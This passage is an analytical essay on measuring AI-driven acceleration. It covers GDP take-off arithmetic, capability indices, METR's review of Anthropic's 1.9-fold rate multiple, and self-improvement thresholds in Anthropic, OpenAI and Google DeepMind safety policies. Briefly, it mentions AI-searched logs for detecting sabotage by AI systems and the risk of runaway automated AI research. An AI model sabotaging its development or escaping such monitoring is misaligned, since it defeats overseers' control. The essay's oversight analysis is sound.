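Other figures for the same boom are much larger. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) cites a Business Today estimate that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.39 percentage points to US growth over the year to September. Estimates like this can be much higher than Furman's if they don't subtract imports or allow for investment the boom displaced. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that AI's contribution to growth in 2025 also shrank once they subtracted imports.

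*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%. The government raised the GDP figure to 4.3% in late November, Axios reported. An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so the revised figure means output rose by about 1.1% in those three months.

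Productivity growth has been respectable but not unusual. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Output per hour can rise without new technology if firms buy more equipment or work their existing equipment harder. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of TFP that removes the effect of working people and equipment harder. It grew by 0.07% in the four quarters to early 2026, less than a month's progress at the baseline of 1% a year. One year of TFP growth is unreliable because TFP is a residual, but the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity is small so far and that the recent pickup mostly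 began before generative AI.

Most recent forecasts are for ordinary or moderately faster growth. The economist Gad Levanon, quoted by EconoTimes, expects 3% to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists surveyed at the end of November expected growth to continue, with little risk of recession soon. They thought the most likely cause of the next recession was a collapse in AI spending. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) cites a study by the Forecasting Research Institute in which about 80% of each group surveyed expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026.

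This agreement is weak evidence against a later explosion, because most people have underestimated the pace of AI itself. But it does mean that the national accounts don't support a claim of many baseline years of economic progress in 2026.

### The first year of a real take-off

Even a sudden take-off would look modest in the first annual GDP figure. Suppose an economy is growing by 2% a year and on 1 July switches to 30%. Statisticians usually compare a calendar year's average output with the previous year's, so they would report growth of about 5% for that year, because faster growth had only six months to raise output. The following year would show 26%, although the economy grew at 30% throughout. A bet that required 30% in annual data would not pay out until the third calendar year.

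A real take-off would also probably start more slowly. The statistics office might first see heavy investment in chips, power and buildings, much of it offset by imports. Prices would rise for whatever was scarce, and other investment would fall. All of this is already happening in the United States. Carollo and colleagues report that prices for memory chips and software have risen enough to raise inflation. Furman finds that spending on nonresidential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13% over the past year, after adjusting for costs.

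An ordinary investment boom would produce the same signs. Better evidence would be fast TFP growth in industries that use AI but don't make it, such as insurance or retail. Nordhaus tests for this in industries outside information technology. Labour's share of income might also fall quickly. Even this evidence could come late, since spending on reorganisation would hold down measured productivity at first, and new AI services might take years to enter the price indexes.

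GDP is a poor early warning of rapid AI change, because several good quarters are weak evidence of it and a year of ordinary growth can't rule out very fast progress in AI. Several years of ordinary growth after AI could do most jobs would be strong evidence that bottlenecks limit growth.

### Questions for a growth claim

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published through the Anthropic Institute, gives three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030. In the extreme one, growth reaches 15% a year. Charles Jones also co-wrote the paper that forecasts 2.5% by 2075. The two are compatible because the scenarios show what would follow from an assumed pace of AI. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives the GDP paths, which start at about $30.98 trillion in January 2026 and by January 2030 reach $33.56 trillion without AI and $44.44 trillion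 in the extreme scenario.

| Question | Answer for the extreme scenario |
|---|---|
| Whose output, and is it total or per person? | Total US output |
| Is the rate an average or a peak? | 15% is the rate by 2030; the four-year average is 9.4% |
| What is the baseline? | Growth of 2.0% a year without AI |
| How many baseline years does it contain? | 18 in four calendar years |
| What produces the growth? | AI does almost half of today's cognitive work |
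| What happens to the people it replaces? | Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |
| Who receives the gains? | Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% |
| How would a statistics office measure it? | The model calculates real output directly, so official figures could differ |
| What would count against it early? | Growth well below 5% in 2027 |

The most extreme of the three scenarios falls far short of a century of progress in a decade. Even at 15% a year, the economy makes 7 baseline years of progress per calendar year, compared with 10 for a century in a decade and 13 for explosive growth. The middle scenario gives about 8 baseline years in four calendar years, and the modest one about 5. If the population grew by 0.5%, 15% growth in total output would be 14.4% per person, and MacAskill's side would still lose the bet.

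The choice of what to measure matters even more. Workers would receive about $20 trillion of the $44.44 trillion, almost exactly what they would earn without AI. The scenario contains 18 baseline years when measured by output, but only about 4, the same as the number of calendar years, when measured by workers' total pay.

The mechanism is plausible only under generous assumptions. If half of cognitive work is a sixth of GDP and AI becomes infinitely good at it, output rises by about 8% if no workers move to other work and about 30% if all the displaced workers do, using the weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.3. The scenario puts output 32% above the path without AI, even though many displaced workers are still unemployed. Much of the gain would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as extra capital or faster innovation. But 葛 (2026), in *程序员转行电工？*, an article for the Chinese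 business news site Yicai, notes that the model leaves out robots and the demand created by building data centres, both of which could add to growth.

The scenario will be easy to check before 2030. If GDP grows by 3% during 2026, reaching $44.44 trillion will require growth of almost 12% a year for the next three years. If it then grows by 5% in 2027, the last two years will need growth of about 15% each, which is the scenario's top rate.

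## Measuring the speed-up in AI development itself

Growth scenarios assume some pace of AI progress, and researchers can measure that pace more directly than its effect on GDP. Some estimate *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Others combine test scores into an index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or Anthropic's internal version of it, the AECI.

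### Effective compute

Suppose a company trains this year's model with four times as much computation as last year's, using better methods that need only a sixth of the computation to reach any given level of capability. Effective compute has then risen 4 × 6 = 24-fold, meaning the old methods would have needed 24 times last year's computation to match the new model.

The fourfold figure is only an illustration, but the sixfold one is Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly gain from better methods. Nobody can observe this gain directly, because companies don't retrain old designs at today's scale. Epoch AI instead compared the capability scores of leading models with the computation used to train them, and estimated how much of the improvement came from each source. In its simplest form, an analysis of this kind fits

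$$\text{capability} = a \ln(\text{training compute}) + b\,t + \text{constant}$$

where t is the date in years, a is the gain from more computation and b is the yearly gain at fixed computation. The yearly gain in efficiency is then e^(b/a). Outsiders often have to estimate how much computation a model used, and if they overestimate how fast it has grown, they credit too little of the progress to better methods.

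On a logarithmic scale, the contributions of the two sources add. In the example, better methods supply 56% of the growth in effective compute (ln 6 / ln 24). To double the pace of progress, effective compute would have to grow 24 × 24 = 576-fold in a year. If training compute still grew fourfold, better methods would have to supply the remaining 144-fold, which is 2.8 times their old pace on the logarithmic scale. In general, if methods supply a share s of the growth, they have to speed up by a factor of 1 + 1/s to double the overall pace. Cotra puts this factor at about 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to a share between a half and two thirds.

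Effective compute has natural units, but measuring it still depends on tests to establish when two models have the same capability. Outsiders also have difficulty calculating it for a single company. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress but could not describe them publicly. The public evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic therefore comes mostly from the index.

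### How the index puts models and tests on one scale

Most tests are useful for only a short time, because a test can't be used to distinguish two models that both score 0% or both score 100%. Epoch AI reports that benchmarks tend to *saturate* within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. To measure progress over a longer period, an analyst has to join easy old tests to hard new ones.

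The ECI does this with *item response theory*, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, it estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A third number, the slope, describes how quickly scores on a benchmark rise as models improve. Leaving aside the score a model could get by guessing, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

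$$p_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where C is capability, D is difficulty and α is the slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

If two benchmarks have a slope of 0.2 and difficulties of 140 and 160, a model with a capability of 150 should score 88% on the easier benchmark and 12% on the harder one. Another model that was tested only on the harder benchmark and scored 50% has a capability of 160, ten points above the first model. The two difficulties are comparable only if other models were tested on both benchmarks.

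*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes this as stitching tests together. Epoch AI first applied it to about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, and found that the frontier rose by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI later stretched the scale to make it easier to read. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, gives the scale's two fixed points as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

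Saturation makes the index imprecise where precision matters most. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, raising the score from 50% to 52% corresponds to 0.4 points of capability, but raising it from 95% to 97% corresponds to 2.7 points. If the index normally rises by 13.6 points a year, the first gain represents about eleven days of progress and the second more than two months. A few badly worded questions could change a score by two percentage points. At a score of 100%, the formula sets no upper limit on capability, so a harder test is needed to establish one.

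Harder tests are also becoming difficult to make. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's evaluations of public models and conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

Anthropic's version of the index (AECI) covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, explains that few results link these benchmarks to Epoch AI's public ones, so an AECI score is not comparable with a public ECI score. Scores from different Anthropic charts may not be comparable either. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that Anthropic used 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8, down from 25 for earlier launches, and that every model's score on the chart changed slightly.

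### The slope ratio and Claude Mythos Preview

To look for acceleration, Anthropic splits the AECI record at the release of some earlier model, fits a straight line to each part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one:

$$\text{slope ratio} = \frac{\text{points per year after the break}}{\text{points per year before the break}}$$

This *slope ratio* is a rate multiple with the earlier segment as its baseline. Anthropic first tested it publicly in April 2026, on Claude Mythos Preview, in a section of the model's system card (the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks). The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. Dividing the slopes gives the ratios Anthropic reported, 1.86 and 4.28.

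*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis, converted the higher ratio into months of progress. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so about two months at 4.28 times the old pace equal 8.6 months. Other estimates for the same period differ.

| Method | Calculation | Baseline months in two calendar months |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in score since Opus 4.6 | 8 points at 15.7 a year | 6 |
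| Height above the old line, plus the time that passed | 5.8 points at 13.6 a year, plus 2 months | 7 |
| Slope ratio | 4.28 × 2 months | 8.6 |

The 8 points in the top row come from reading the two scores off Anthropic's chart. A slope of 67.4 would have produced a rise of about 11 points in that time, and according to the analysis, its readings may be off. The second row uses a form of date matching. Anthropic's frontier had followed a line rising 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, at a level the line would have reached about five months later.

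Some analysts also converted the jump into METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd expected about 40 hours, while *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87. The longest task in METR's test takes 30 hours, so it was hard to tell from the test which estimate was closer. Todd also expected a horizon of about six hours at an 80% success rate, which would again be about six months of progress in two months.

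Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored only 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the normal error. This did not lower the slope ratio, because Anthropic calculates it from models that set a new record, and Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview. The ratio can therefore reflect a jump while leaving out later models that return to trend without setting a record.

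Opus 4.7 is only weak evidence against a lasting speed-up, though. Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new class of larger models, so its jump may have come from a one-off increase in size, which a smaller Opus model would not share. Opus 4.7 also came too soon for Mythos Preview to have helped much in building it. Anthropic credited the gains to human research. If the increase in size was the cause, the index should have jumped once and then continued at its old slope. By the autumn there was enough data to check this.

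### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the company gave it data on both main stages of model training: pretraining (learning from huge amounts of text) and reinforcement learning (practising tasks and being rewarded for success). METR also saw how much computation each stage used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. It reviewed staff numbers and AI usage, and held about fifteen interviews.

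Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not try the unreleased models itself or ask to. To put these models on the same timeline as public ones, METR dated each by the day most Anthropic employees could start using it.

METR's work was independent within limits. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

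Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic said its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

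The main public result, the rate multiple of 1.9 for AECI scores, has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of models and the assumptions about task difficulty add more uncertainty. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, the past year would contain about 13 months of baseline progress, and at 2.9, nearly 35.

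Epoch AI had expected its method to do better. In simulations, it reliably detected a twofold speed-up within two to three months. The simulated data had a single clean break, whereas Anthropic's series contains only a few models of several sizes. METR also notes that the benchmarks behind the series are increasingly saturated.

METR offers two explanations for why its estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. If Anthropic's older scores were too low, part of the apparent speed-up is a correction and the lower figure is closer to the truth. If other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, the estimate from Anthropic's models is more reliable.

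The timing of reasoning models suggests another explanation for the lower multiple. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), observes that the doubling of the public frontier's pace in 2024 was a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no similar change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. On this view, Anthropic got the gains from training on reasoning tasks about a year after OpenAI did, and each company has sped up only once. A baseline that covers all developers already includes OpenAI's faster period, so one would expect a lower multiple. This view also implies that Anthropic is probably not moving at three and a half times its early 2024 pace, as it would be if its models had followed the public frontier.

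This view fits the public scores but leads to different predictions from METR's. If Anthropic is only catching up, its pace should stay the same, and OpenAI's should not double again. If AI is speeding up the research, both companies should keep accelerating as their models improve. One year of scores from one company can't distinguish these possibilities, and the evidence METR found most informative is not public.

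The scores also don't show when and how the pace changed. According to Mowshowitz, one could argue from public models alone that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace. The newer unreleased models rule that out. But dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a steeper line, and found that this also fits quite well.

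| Treatment of the AECI data | Rate multiple |
|---|---|
| METR's main fit, one bend in October 2025 | 1.9 |
| METR's alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's fit with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay: a jump at Mythos Preview, then a steeper line | 1.63 |
| dprkay: the same jump, with the steeper line starting ten weeks later | 1.69 |

All of dprkay's lines go through much the same scores as METR's, so they imply similar total progress by Anthropic's models since October 2025. They imply different current rates of improvement, because a jump adds to total progress without raising the current rate. A claim of "two years of progress in the past year" can therefore be right even if the next year will bring only 1.6 years of progress.

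METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

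### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR reached its figure of about 80% partly by elimination. After it ruled out faster growth in training compute, the remaining explanations were hiring, better methods that people had found without much help from AI, and AI's contribution to the research. METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026. As Cotra notes, the 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

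The interviews gave mixed support. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring, and one preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted but labelled a non-AI factor.

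The 80% is AI's share of the extra pace, so AI's contribution depends on the size of the speed-up. If progress is running at twice the old rate, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without it the rate multiple would be 1.2. If the true rate multiple is 1.3, AI adds only 0.24.

Even this calculation involves a choice, because the effects of different causes can multiply. Suppose hiring alone would raise the pace 1.2-fold and AI alone 1.67-fold, so together they double it. Removing AI now would cut the pace from 2 to 1.2 times the original, so AI's share of the increase is 80%. Adding AI before the hiring would have raised it only from 1 to 1.67 times the original, so its share is 67%. The 13-point difference comes from the two acting together, and no measurement can assign it to one of them.

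### From faster coding to faster progress

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its engineers each contributed about eight times as much code per day as before AI tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

In July, METR (2026) calculated what the eightfold figure would imply for research if the new code were as good as the old. If coding took half of a researcher's working time before AI, and the other half did not change, a standard production function gives an overall gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Other standard functions also gave more than 2. METR's figure leaves out any help AI gives with the rest of the job, so the true gain could be higher.

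A researcher who works 2.8 times as fast does not make progress 2.8 times as fast, because new ideas need experiments and experiments need computing power. Better methods are also only one source of progress alongside growth in training compute. A simple model that combines these points is

$$R = 1 - s + s\,L^{w}$$

where R is the rate multiple, L is how many times faster researchers work, w is the importance of their labour relative to computing power for experiments, and s is the share of progress that better methods supply. Training compute and experiments continue at their old pace.

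| Researchers' speed-up | w = 0.3, s = 0.5 | w = 0.5, s = 0.5 | w = 0.5, s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 4-fold | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 12-fold | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 40-fold | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.0 |

Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold speed-up of researchers' work would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, which matches the last column. Anthropic has suggested that doubling the pace of progress would take about a 40-fold uplift, which matches the column with a weight of 0.3. The two therefore disagree largely about how much extra thinking can achieve when experiments are limited, which was also the main point of disagreement over MacAskill and Moorhouse's century in a decade. Nobody has published a good measurement of this weight for AI research.

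The model also needs a strict definition of "researchers' speed-up". Greenblatt gives one in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A fourfold "serial labor acceleration" means that Anthropic would be equally happy either keeping its AI tools or having no AI but technical staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing. This is far more demanding than writing code four times as fast. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing a fourfold acceleration when Mythos Preview came out.

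Hiring more researchers is a poor substitute for speeding up each one, because they get in each other's way. Cotra describes a tenfold speed-up as a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

Cotra works backwards from METR's result. If better methods have made progress 2 to 3 times faster, and labour and experiments matter equally, researchers must have sped up by the square of that, or 4- to 9-fold. Cotra uses 2 to 3 instead of 2.5 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size and cause of the speed-up.

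The uplift needed grows from that starting level. Because ideas get harder to find, a one-off rise in research effort raises the pace only for a while, after which it falls back to what the growth in effort can sustain. To keep the pace doubled without faster growth in computing power, Anthropic's researchers would have to keep getting faster. Cotra estimates, with wide uncertainty, that they would need about a tenfold uplift after several months at the doubled pace.

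Staff at Anthropic say that AI makes them about 12 times as fast, which fits this estimate. But the agreement is weak support, because both numbers are rough and the estimate is sensitive to w, the weight given to labour. If w were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same reasoning would require an uplift of 10- to 39-fold, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

### What staff surveys are worth

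In a spring poll, Anthropic's staff put the uplift from Mythos Preview at about fourfold. By October, the average answer for the most capable internal model was about twelvefold. Both polls were informal and ran on the company's Slack. The spring poll was voluntary and had 130 responses. Respondents chose from a list of options, and the question gave 1.25 as an example, which may have influenced their answers. In October, staff voted with emoji reactions, and according to Brinsa, METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

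A better poll would still have some of these problems. AI changes which tasks people do, and they may take on work that once wasn't worth their time. Someone who finishes in an hour what would have taken a week may report an enormous speed-up, even though the work adds little to the company's progress. Anthropic itself warned that quick reactions were unlikely to produce reliable figures, partly because employees had moved to different kinds of work.

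METR had criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys before. METR (2026), reviewing the company's February risk report, found that a survey of model users gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but for other reasons, including its own evaluations.

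Experiments are a better check on people's impressions. In a METR experiment in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. METR (2026) thought that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but its newer data were only very weak evidence of how much faster. Pay had dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on any one task.

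People's own estimates of their speed-up are therefore most useful for comparing answers to the same question over time. A rise from 4 to 12 within months probably means that something changed, provided the same kinds of people answered. In the simple model, if labour and experiments are equally important and methods supply half of progress, that rise would increase the rate multiple from 1.5 to 2.2.

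### Forecasts of years compressed into months

Before METR had access to Anthropic's data, it ran a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, in which it asked experts for predictions about many years of AI progress being compressed into months. METR asked because AI agents might, in less than a decade, match human researchers on difficult projects that take months, and some economic models predict a dramatic acceleration if that happens.

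Those forecasts describe a much larger change than METR measured. Three years of progress in four months, for example, is a rate multiple of 9. Under the simple model, with labour and experiments equally important, researchers would have to work about 290 times as fast if methods supply half of progress, or about 140 times as fast if they supply three quarters. People could not direct and review research at that speed, so such a forecast depends on AI systems doing most of the work alone, or on computing power for experiments also growing much faster. In October 2026, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described early "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress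 from accelerating further over the next year.

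## Writing a rule that triggers on compressed years

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written comparable thresholds. A company can breach a rule like this, so small differences in wording matter more than in a forecast.

### The thresholds of three companies

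Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July, Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automating the research.

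An acceleration is dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. The normal rate is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research, or the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations, whichever is higher. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration.

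A footnote explains that if a baseline year combined a 3-fold rise in training compute with a 3-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, effective compute would grow 9-fold a year, and doubling the rate of progress would mean 81-fold growth a year. Anthropic adds that doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a much higher threshold. A model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. The speed-up has to last for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time, which implies a baseline of about 20 weeks per generation.

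The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets no numerical threshold. One of its levels is reached when AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and another when a model can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Overall AI capabilities | One generation of models | AI progress |
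| Baseline | The expected rate or the fastest extended past rate, both without much AI help | Time taken in 2024 | Historical rates |
| Rate multiple | 2 | 5 | "Substantially" above 1 |
| How long it must last | Not stated | Several months | Not stated |
| AI's role | Plausibly a substantial cause | Must cause the improvement | People used it to speed up development |

If the rule leaves out the number, nobody can argue that 1.9 is safely below the threshold, but outsiders can't tell when the company has crossed it.

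### How Anthropic's baseline moved

Anthropic's 2025 policy compared one year's growth in effective compute with two years at the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic put that average at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly 1,000-fold. The 81-fold growth in the current example would equal about 1.2 baseline years on that scale. The 9-fold baseline is only an illustration, so this difference isn't evidence that Anthropic lowered its threshold. But a rule should state its threshold in baseline years, not as a fixed multiple of compute, because the same multiple equals a different number of years under a different baseline.

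Version 3.0, in February 2026, still referred to "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" in a single year. Anthropic (2026) explains that readers could take this to mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that it meant the pace of progress.

The current text gives no dates for the baseline, and the choice of dates can change the threshold a lot. On the slopes in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, double the pace before April 2024 is 16.6 points a year, not far above the 15.5 that followed. A rule with the earlier baseline would almost have triggered on reasoning models, which people invented without much help from AI. Using the later pace as the baseline would put the threshold at 31. The current wording avoids a false alarm, but it leaves Anthropic to decide when AI's contribution became "significant". If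 the company decided that this happened only in the spring of 2026, the fast months before then would count toward the baseline and raise the threshold.

"Three model generations" is also loose. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April. If each release counts as a generation, an "extended" period can be as short as five months.

In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that AI tools do not cross the threshold if they only keep AI progress at its past pace, even if progress would have slowed to half that pace without them. Its reason was that the trend might simply continue without accelerating. That makes sense for a rule meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. But a company could come to depend almost entirely on AI researchers without triggering this part of the rule, until they could replace its whole research staff. Anthropic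 concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### The estimates approach 2

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models the company had on 15 July. Brinsa reports that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

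METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Estimate or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in public | Below 2 |
| August | Anthropic, in private | Just below 2, plausibly above |
| Late September | Anthropic, on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Early November | Anthropic, to investors | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
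| 5 November | METR | 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| 6 November | Cotra | Already crossed |

The September figure comes from Mowshowitz, and Cotra quotes the statement to investors from Anthropic's securities filing. The estimates use different data, so the drop in September doesn't mean research slowed down.

Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends partly on the phrase "observe or expect". A company that expects the pace to double meets this condition before it measures a doubling. Telling investors that something "may" happen soon is slightly weaker than expecting it. The condition on AI's role is easier to meet, because Anthropic's policy requires only that a substantial AI contribution be plausible, and METR's guess of 80% easily satisfies that.

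### What crossing the threshold changes

Under the policy, a model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold. The consequences depend on that conclusion, not on METR's or Cotra's judgement.

Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop development. Anthropic must obtain at least one full external review of any risk report that covers highly capable models and has significant redactions. It also commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or if all its competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Both conditions require strong evidence about competitors, so neither is likely to apply while several companies are closely matched and publish little.

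Anthropic lists other measures for this level, including central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of sabotage or misconduct. It recommends that the whole industry protect models even against attackers backed by powerful states. But it will not commit to this on its own, arguing that if a careful company pauses, the least careful ones will set the pace. OpenAI's 2025 framework was much stricter, requiring the company to halt development at its critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

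A mild response makes the rule less protective, but it also gives the company less reason to dispute the number. If a reading of 2.0 stopped all training and 1.9 did nothing, everyone at the company would have a reason to want 1.9.

### Limits based on other measures

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a different basis for limits. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text, and its logarithm is the *pretraining loss*, the average surprise per token:

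$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here p_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki argues that most new capabilities come from better prediction, and expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI.

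This is a limit on a level, so it doesn't require a baseline year or an explanation of why progress sped up. But the scale must mean the same thing at every company. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, but one divides it into 1.3 times as many tokens. If the model with fewer tokens has a loss of 0.90, the other has a loss of 0.69, which is already inside Pachocki's window. Measuring the loss per word or per character would remove this difference.

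OpenAI's loss data also give a much larger rate multiple than any benchmark index. Pachocki published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample from OpenAI's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Since the sample is all code, training on more code could lower the loss without improving the model at other tasks.

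A multiple of 7.1 exceeds the fivefold threshold in OpenAI's 2025 framework. But OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, which hardly changed the loss. Whether OpenAI has crossed the threshold could therefore depend on whether "generational" refers to prediction or to what the finished model can do.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and explaining why it is a poor basis for a limit. The loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to *Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, companies can also shift the figure by changing how they train or format the test, and a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

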